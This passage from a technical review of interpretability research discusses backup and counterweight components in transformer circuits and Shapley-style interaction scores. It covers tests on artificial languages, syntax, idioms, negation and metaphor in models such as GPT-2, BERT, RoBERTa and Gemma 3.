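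The OR edges into a component nearly always came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. For example, induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, needed input both from heads that detect duplicate tokens and from heads that attend to the previous token.

The researchers then tested three circuit-finding methods on three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found by the combined procedure hurt performance more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was largest for EAP, which misses every OR edge when it uses noising alone. Circuits found by the combined procedure also varied less between random seeds.

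When run alone, however, the combined circuits were about as faithful to the full model as the noising circuits, except with EAP, where they were more faithful. This makes sense because one input is enough to keep an OR gate on. The backups matter only for predicting what would happen if the main parts were removed. All of these experiments used GPT-2 small.

### Finding a dormant backup

Denoising finds a backup only if the backup is already active on the original prompt, because restoring a dormant backup's original activation restores nothing useful. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on those three numbers can distinguish the two.

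Conditional co-ablation measures each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of main components, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. The change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all Möbius interactions that link it to members of the removed set. If the set has only one component, this sum is the mixed difference for the pair.

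In the indirect-object task, ranking the other heads after removing the three name movers placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When other sets of three heads were removed instead, the damage was similar but the figure fell from 94% to 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

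Gradients worked almost as well when used in the same way. Applying a version of AtP\* before and after the removal and comparing the scores gave 94%. The older methods had failed mainly because they tested the model in only one state. However, the new test requires the researcher to know the main components already, and it takes two runs for every candidate.

### Backups or counterweights?

Compensation doesn't prove that a backup has switched on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating parts, which it calls counterweights, were already working against the main part, and that removing the main part merely releases this opposition.

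They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the output that separates true from false. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons by a dose $\lambda$, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through zero to its value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution of each later component $r$. A backup that switches on should show little change at first and then a jump. Most contributions instead followed a straight line:

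$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Of 81 neurons and other directions in the later layers, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of those 68, which makes them counterweights. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the test could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. The researchers chose these 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

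Removing parts together can't distinguish a backup from a later part that follows the same linear rule throughout. Suppose the main part adds $\lambda$, which is normally 1, and a later part adds $0.3 - 0.5\lambda$. The normal output is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It is 0.3 without the main part, 1 without the later part, and 0 without both. Removing both lowers the output by 0.8, while the separate effects, a loss of 0.5 and a gain of 0.2, add up to a loss of 0.3. The joint loss is larger than that sum, as it would be with a backup.

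In this example, the output depends linearly on the main part's signal, so a gradient and an ablation both correctly give the main part a total effect of 0.5. The only mistake would be to conclude that the main part itself adds no more than that. With an OR gate, both tests give zero, and neither shows what removing both parts would do.

Both processes may occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a November 2026 paper on compression, removes ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. As more are removed, the backup heads respond more strongly, while other heads that had been suppressing the copied token almost stop doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups doesn't produce the same response, so the backups must react at least partly to changes that reach them through other components.

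## Do interaction scores reveal how language models handle grammar, idiom and negation?

Interaction scores can recover the rules that small, specially trained models follow, but nobody has shown that they do the same for large language models. In GPT-2 and BERT, words in the same idiom interact more strongly than other words, but interaction strength is only weakly related to grammar. Most of the evidence on negation comes from single examples.

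### Plausible and faithful scores

A score is plausible if it matches what people expect, and faithful if it matches what the model does. Researchers can check plausibility by comparing scores with a linguist's analysis. Faithfulness is harder to check, because nobody knows the true interactions in a large model.

Suppose a model calls a film review negative whenever it contains "bad", and ignores "not". A faithful method would report no interaction between the two words. The fault is in the model, though a linguist might blame the method. Conversely, a method that always gave neighbouring words high scores would find many grammatically related pairs, whatever the model was doing.

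Integrated Hessians gave "not" and "bad" a positive interaction score in DistilBERT. That score is plausible, but one example sentence can't show that it is faithful. SPEX tests faithfulness by using its scores to predict the model's output on masked text. This tests all the scores together, so it doesn't show whether the score for a particular grammatical relation is right.

### Small models with known rules

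Jumelet and Zuidema avoided the problem by training models on artificial languages. Each model had to decide whether a string of symbols was well formed, and the ill-formed strings differed from well-formed ones by a single symbol. They trained until the models made no mistakes on the training or test strings, and argued that a model could be perfectly accurate only by using the rules of the language.

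They used three languages:

- **Identity rule.** The first two symbols must match, and the rest are random. "aabcb" is well formed and "cabcb" isn't.
- **Dyck-2.** Round and square brackets must nest properly, as in "([])".
- **Palindromes.** The second half mirrors the first in a separate set of symbols, as in "abBA".

The symbols that should interact are clear in each language: the first two, the matching brackets, or the mirrored symbols. The main results are for one-layer LSTMs with 20 hidden units, and small transformers behaved similarly.

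To measure success, Jumelet and Zuidema took each symbol and ranked the others by how strongly they interacted with it. They called their measure the average relative rank:

$$ARR = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{I}} \frac{R(\Gamma_i)_j}{N-1}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of pairs that should interact, $N$ is the length of the string, and $R(\Gamma_i)_j$ is the rank of symbol $j$ in the row of scores for symbol $i$, from 0 for the weakest to $N-1$ for the strongest. In a string of five symbols, a true partner with the second-strongest score contributes 3/4. A method that always ranks the true partner first gets 1, and random scores get about 0.5. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can do well even if the sizes of the scores are wrong.

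The comparison included the Shapley interaction index, the Shapley–Taylor index, Integrated Hessians and the plain Hessian, along with two simpler methods, Group Ablation and Archipelago. Group Ablation removes both symbols and records the change in output. Archipelago keeps a group of symbols and replaces everything else. Neither formula subtracts the symbols' separate effects, though Archipelago looks for non-additive effects when it chooses its groups.

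The table compares two baselines, a zero embedding and a sample of other well-formed strings:

| Method | Identity, zero | Identity, sampled | Dyck-2, zero | Dyck-2, sampled | Palindromes, zero | Palindromes, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
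| Shapley–Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93 on the identity rule but only 0.41 on Dyck-2 and 0.52 on palindromes.

For most methods, the baseline mattered more than the choice of method. For example, suppose the baseline for "()" replaces each bracket with the other type. "()" and "[]" are well formed and score 1, while "[)" and "(]" are not and score 0, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. This is exclusive-or with its outputs reversed. If the baseline is a zero embedding instead, the interaction depends on how the model responds to a vector that was absent from its training.

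With the swapped baseline, both Shapley indices and Group Ablation scored 1.00 on Dyck-2, and Integrated Hessians scored 0.84. But this baseline relies on knowing the rules in advance, and it has no obvious equivalent in English. Sampling replacements that fit the remaining brackets worked almost as well, with both Shapley indices scoring 0.99. Doing the same for real text would require a second language model to propose the replacements.

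Group Ablation's perfect score of 1.00 is odd, because swapping both brackets of a matched pair leaves the string well formed. The output barely changes, so the published formula gives the pair a score near zero, which should rank it lowest. The perfect score makes sense only if pairs with small changes were ranked as strong interactions.

Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail. That is too strong for the identity rule, where each method scored 1.00 with one type of baseline. Integrated Hessians did so only with well-formed strings, falling to 0.31 with ill-formed ones, while Archipelago did so only with ill-formed strings. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have no way to choose between the baselines.

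The test also doesn't show how the models check the rules internally. When the baseline consists of real symbols, a Shapley index depends only on the model's outputs for strings of symbols, and the rules determine a perfect model's outputs. The high scores therefore show mainly that the formula picks out the right pairs for this kind of rule.

### From brackets to English sentences

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, which they had trained further to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. The sentences came from CoLA, which includes sentences with errors of syntax, meaning or word form. They used only sentences of up to 14 tokens, short enough to compute the Shapley indices exactly.

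This time they compared the scores with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", the parent of "sugar" is "mixed". They measured how highly each word's parent ranked among its interactions:

| Method | Zero embedding | Padding token | Words sampled separately | Words sampled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
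| Shapley interaction index | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.58 | 0.52 | – | – |

Most scores were well above chance, but the pattern differed from that on the artificial languages. The zero embedding had done poorly there but gave some of the best results here. Group Ablation had worked well on brackets and palindromes when replacements were sampled together, but here the same approach scored at chance.

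The scores in this table may also partly reflect distance. A word's parent is often close by, and nearby words also interact more strongly for reasons unrelated to grammar. Comparing the results with random scores doesn't separate the effect of grammar from that of distance. A fairer comparison would check whether parents rank higher than other words at the same distance.

These scores correlated only weakly (0.14) with RoBERTa's acceptability judgments. Jumelet and Zuidema take this to mean that the structure they extracted only partly drives the model's understanding of a sentence.

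They give two possible explanations for the difference between the artificial languages and English. Methods that work on small languages may not work on a large model, or the methods may have worked and RoBERTa may rely less on dependency structure than expected. They call the gap between controlled tests and real models the Attribution Generalisation problem. They also think it would be premature to dismiss small tests, since it isn't yet clear which properties of a task matter.

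One compromise is to make the artificial language more like English. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, learned a grammar with 2.5 million rules from 500,000 parsed sentences and used it to generate 7.5 million new sentences. Because the grammar produced the text, it gives the exact probability of every word. A small GPT-2 trained on this text closely matched those probabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

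The generated text is poorer than real English. Models trained on a sample of the original sentences predicted their own text much more accurately than models trained on the generated text predicted theirs, which suggests that the grammar had lost some of the cues that help predict words. Jumelet used the models to study how they learn parts of speech, not to test interaction scores, and describes scaling up such tests to realistic text as an open problem.

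### Idioms and syntax in GPT-2 and BERT

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, looked for linguistic patterns across many sentences instead. They compared GPT-2, an autoregressive model that predicts the next token from the ones before it, with BERT, a masked model that fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. They used Wikipedia passages cut to 20 tokens.

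They estimated Shapley–Taylor scores from random samples of word orders. The output was the model's full set of next-token probabilities, so each pair of words had one interaction value for every token in the vocabulary. They treated these values as a vector and divided its norm by the norm for the full text. The score has no sign, so it can't distinguish words that duplicate each other from words that change each other's meaning. Part of it may come from the softmax, which can create interactions by itself.

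Interaction scores fell steadily with the distance between the two words and with the pair's distance from the word to be predicted. Average scores were roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for GPT-2 and 0.2 to 0.3 for BERT. Singhvi and colleagues infer that the models treat distant text more like a bag of words. Because distance clearly affects the scores, the researchers compared idioms and grammatical relations only with other pairs at the same two distances.

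For idioms, an automatic tagger separated expressions like "close call", where neither word has its usual meaning, from expressions like "near miss", where the words often occur together but keep their meanings. In both models, pairs in expressions like "close call" interacted most, followed by pairs in expressions like "near miss", and both kinds were above the average for all pairs. The paper plots these differences but doesn't give a single effect size.

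The comparison between "close call" and "near miss" is the most informative. If interaction reflected only how often words occur together, the two kinds of expression should score about the same. The extra interaction in true idioms suggests that the models also respond to the change in meaning, but the two kinds could differ in other ways, such as how easily the words predict each other, so this isn't proof.

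The results on syntax are much weaker. The researchers counted the dependency-tree links between two words and correlated that count with the words' interaction at each combination of distances. In GPT-2, all the statistically significant correlations were between −0.05 and −0.09, so words closer in the tree interacted slightly more. Even a correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, although the researchers call the correlation strong in their introduction. In BERT, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to +0.04.

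An earlier version of the study, the preprint *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), came to the opposite conclusion about which model relies on syntax. It found negative correlations in both models, with stronger ones in BERT. A still earlier abstract, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, also reported that masked models rely more on syntax. The preprint used 50-token passages, and the main text of the 2025 paper doesn't discuss the reversal. With effects this small, changes in the setup could easily alter the result. The idiom effect is more stable and appears in all three versions, though the preprint found it in GPT-2 mainly at larger distances.

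Singhvi and colleagues also report in the preprint that, in English, German and Turkish, pieces of the same word interacted less than the average pair of neighbouring tokens. They suggest that a missing piece is easy to guess from the rest of the word, so restoring it adds little. Interaction strength is therefore not a general sign of whether two tokens belong together.

All of this evidence is correlational and comes from small models. The researchers recommend testing next whether the interactions have a causal role in how a model processes structure.

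### How much does one word change another word's score?

Most interaction scores give a pair of words one number, which doesn't show whether "not" changes the role of "bad" or the other way round. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) propose directional scores. Their approach starts from any method that gives each word its own score and measures how much that score depends on each of the other words.

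Let $\phi_i(S)$ be the score of word $i$ when only the words in $S$ are present. The meta-attribution from word $j$ to word $i$ is

$$\varphi_{j \to i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|S|}}\,\big[\phi_i(S \cup \{i,j\}) - \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})\big]$$

This is a Shapley value in which the other words are the players and the score of word $i$ is the payoff. Word $i$ is always present. Its score alone, $\phi_i(\{i\})$, counts as its individual effect, which adds up with the other words' contributions to its ordinary score.

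In the invented "not bad" example, "bad" has a Shapley value of −0.8 alone and 0 in the phrase, so the meta-attribution from "not" to "bad" is +0.8. "Not" has a value of −0.2 alone and 0.6 in the phrase, so the meta-attribution from "bad" to "not" is also +0.8.

The two directions are equal here because the Shapley value splits every joint effect equally. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this is always true when the underlying method is the Shapley value, and that each direction is half of the Shapley–Taylor score. With Integrated Gradients as the underlying method, the two directions add up to the Sum of Powers score. In both cases, individual effects don't include pairwise effects, whereas with Integrated Hessians they do.

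Other methods give different directions for the same function. For $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ with a baseline of zero, write $I$ for the joint term $x_1x_2^2$:

| Underlying method | From $x_2$ to $x_1$ | From $x_1$ to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $I/2$ | $I/2$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $I/3$ | $2I/3$ |
| Gradient times input | $I$ | $2I$ |

The direction therefore depends on both the model and how the underlying method divides credit. A larger score from "not" to "bad" would not by itself show that the model treats "not" as modifying "bad".

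### A transformer that adds and subtracts

Baniecki and colleagues illustrate the method on a transformer with only 760 parameters. It takes two integers from −9 to 9 with a plus or minus sign between them, and outputs the result. Its error is close to zero, even on pairs of numbers not in its training data. They also trained it to handle a mask token, so that it predicts the average result over the possibilities when part of the input is missing.

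The minus sign works much like negation, because it reverses the sign of the number that follows. If the model has learned the task exactly and the missing parts average out to zero, a minus sign alone should contribute nothing, since the next number could be positive or negative. The number −5 alone should also contribute nothing, since it could be added or subtracted. Together they add 5 to the result, so the whole effect is an interaction.

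The meta-attributions based on Shapley values fit this expectation. The individual effect of −5 was small, and most of its score came from the minus sign. Integrated Hessians also found the interaction, but wrongly gave the minus sign an individual effect.

The result was less clear with AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backwards through a transformer's layers. The minus sign contributed +5.38 to the score of −5, but −5 contributed −1.95 to the score of the minus sign. This difference in sign comes from how AttnLRP assigns credit in this network, not from the arithmetic. The meta-attributions help explain AttnLRP's scores more directly than they explain the model's calculation.

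### "Not bad" in Gemma 3

The same paper applies the AttnLRP version to eight Gemma 3 models, open language models from Google. The models have 1 to 27 billion parameters, and half were further trained to follow instructions. The researchers wrote 21 prompts, marked two to four pairs of interacting words in each, and averaged the scores over answers of up to 100 tokens. One prompt asks for the sentiment of a travel review that calls a trip to Sydney "not bad".

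They measured how many of the labelled pairs appeared among the highest-scoring pairs, up to the top 15%. This is a fairly loose standard. A 30-token prompt has 870 pairs when each direction counts separately, so the top 15% contains about 130.

As a baseline, they scored each pair by adding the two words' ordinary AttnLRP scores and taking the absolute value of the sum. Pairs of words with opposite scores therefore rank low. They chose this deliberately, because single-word scores are least informative when they cancel, but it makes the baseline easier for meta-attributions to beat. Adding the absolute values of the two scores would have been a stronger baseline.

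Highlighted examples include "not" with "bad", "false" with "positive" and "market" with "crash". Repeated words, such as two mentions of "patient", sometimes had negative interactions, which is consistent with the repetition being redundant. Model size made no significant difference, but the models without instruction training gave different results, possibly because they didn't interpret some of the prompts correctly.

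Baniecki and colleagues describe the language-model test as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts, and say that a rigorous comparison of methods would also have to measure faithfulness. Agreement with labels shows only that the scores are plausible. The researchers suggest that future work could test faithfulness by removing or restoring the highest-scoring pairs and checking whether the output changes as the scores predict.

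### Metaphor and inference

*Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions* (Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses interaction scores to study metaphor. The model receives a literal sentence and a metaphorical one, and classifies the second as following from the first or contradicting it. For example, "The faculty meeting was a war" follows from a sentence that calls the meeting highly aggressive.

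They also gave the models up to three hints: the source of the metaphor (such as conflict), its target (such as discussion), and a written explanation of the correct label. They tested five models on 1,500 sentence pairs, treating each hint as a feature and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, as the output.

For Mistral-7B without worked examples in the prompt, the F1 scores were:

| Hints | F1 |
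|---|---|
| none | 0.632 |
| source | 0.547 |
| explanation | 0.839 |
| source and explanation | 0.803 |

The interaction between the source and the explanation is 0.803 − 0.547 − 0.839 + 0.632 = +0.049. The source hint lowers F1 by 0.085 on its own and by 0.036 when the explanation is present, so the positive interaction means only that the hint does less harm alongside the explanation. Sengupta and colleagues, however, read a positive interaction as a sign that the model gets additional information from having both.

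According to the paper's table, adding the explanation alone raised F1 for the two smallest models and lowered it for the three larger ones, with and without worked examples. The text, however, states that the explanation improved F1 in all settings. The researchers analysed interactions only in the two smallest models because the analysis required so much computing. A quarter of the dataset took about 40 hours on one GPU, even after they had grouped words into phrases. The interaction results may therefore not carry over to the larger models.

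For single sentences, Sengupta and colleagues also treated phrases as features. In the faculty-meeting example, "a war" and the hint "conflict/violence" both had high scores. They see this as evidence that the model reasons metaphorically, in a way that resembles human interpretation, by understanding a meeting through the structure of a conflict.

High scores for "a war" don't require such reasoning, because a model that merely associates "war" with "aggressive" would also depend on that phrase. Sanchez-Bayona (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested metaphor interpretation across several datasets, tasks and prompts, and concluded that surface features matter more than deep understanding. Researchers could separate reasoning from word association by comparing metaphorical sentences with literal ones that contain the same words, but Sengupta and colleagues used only the metaphorical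 part of their dataset.
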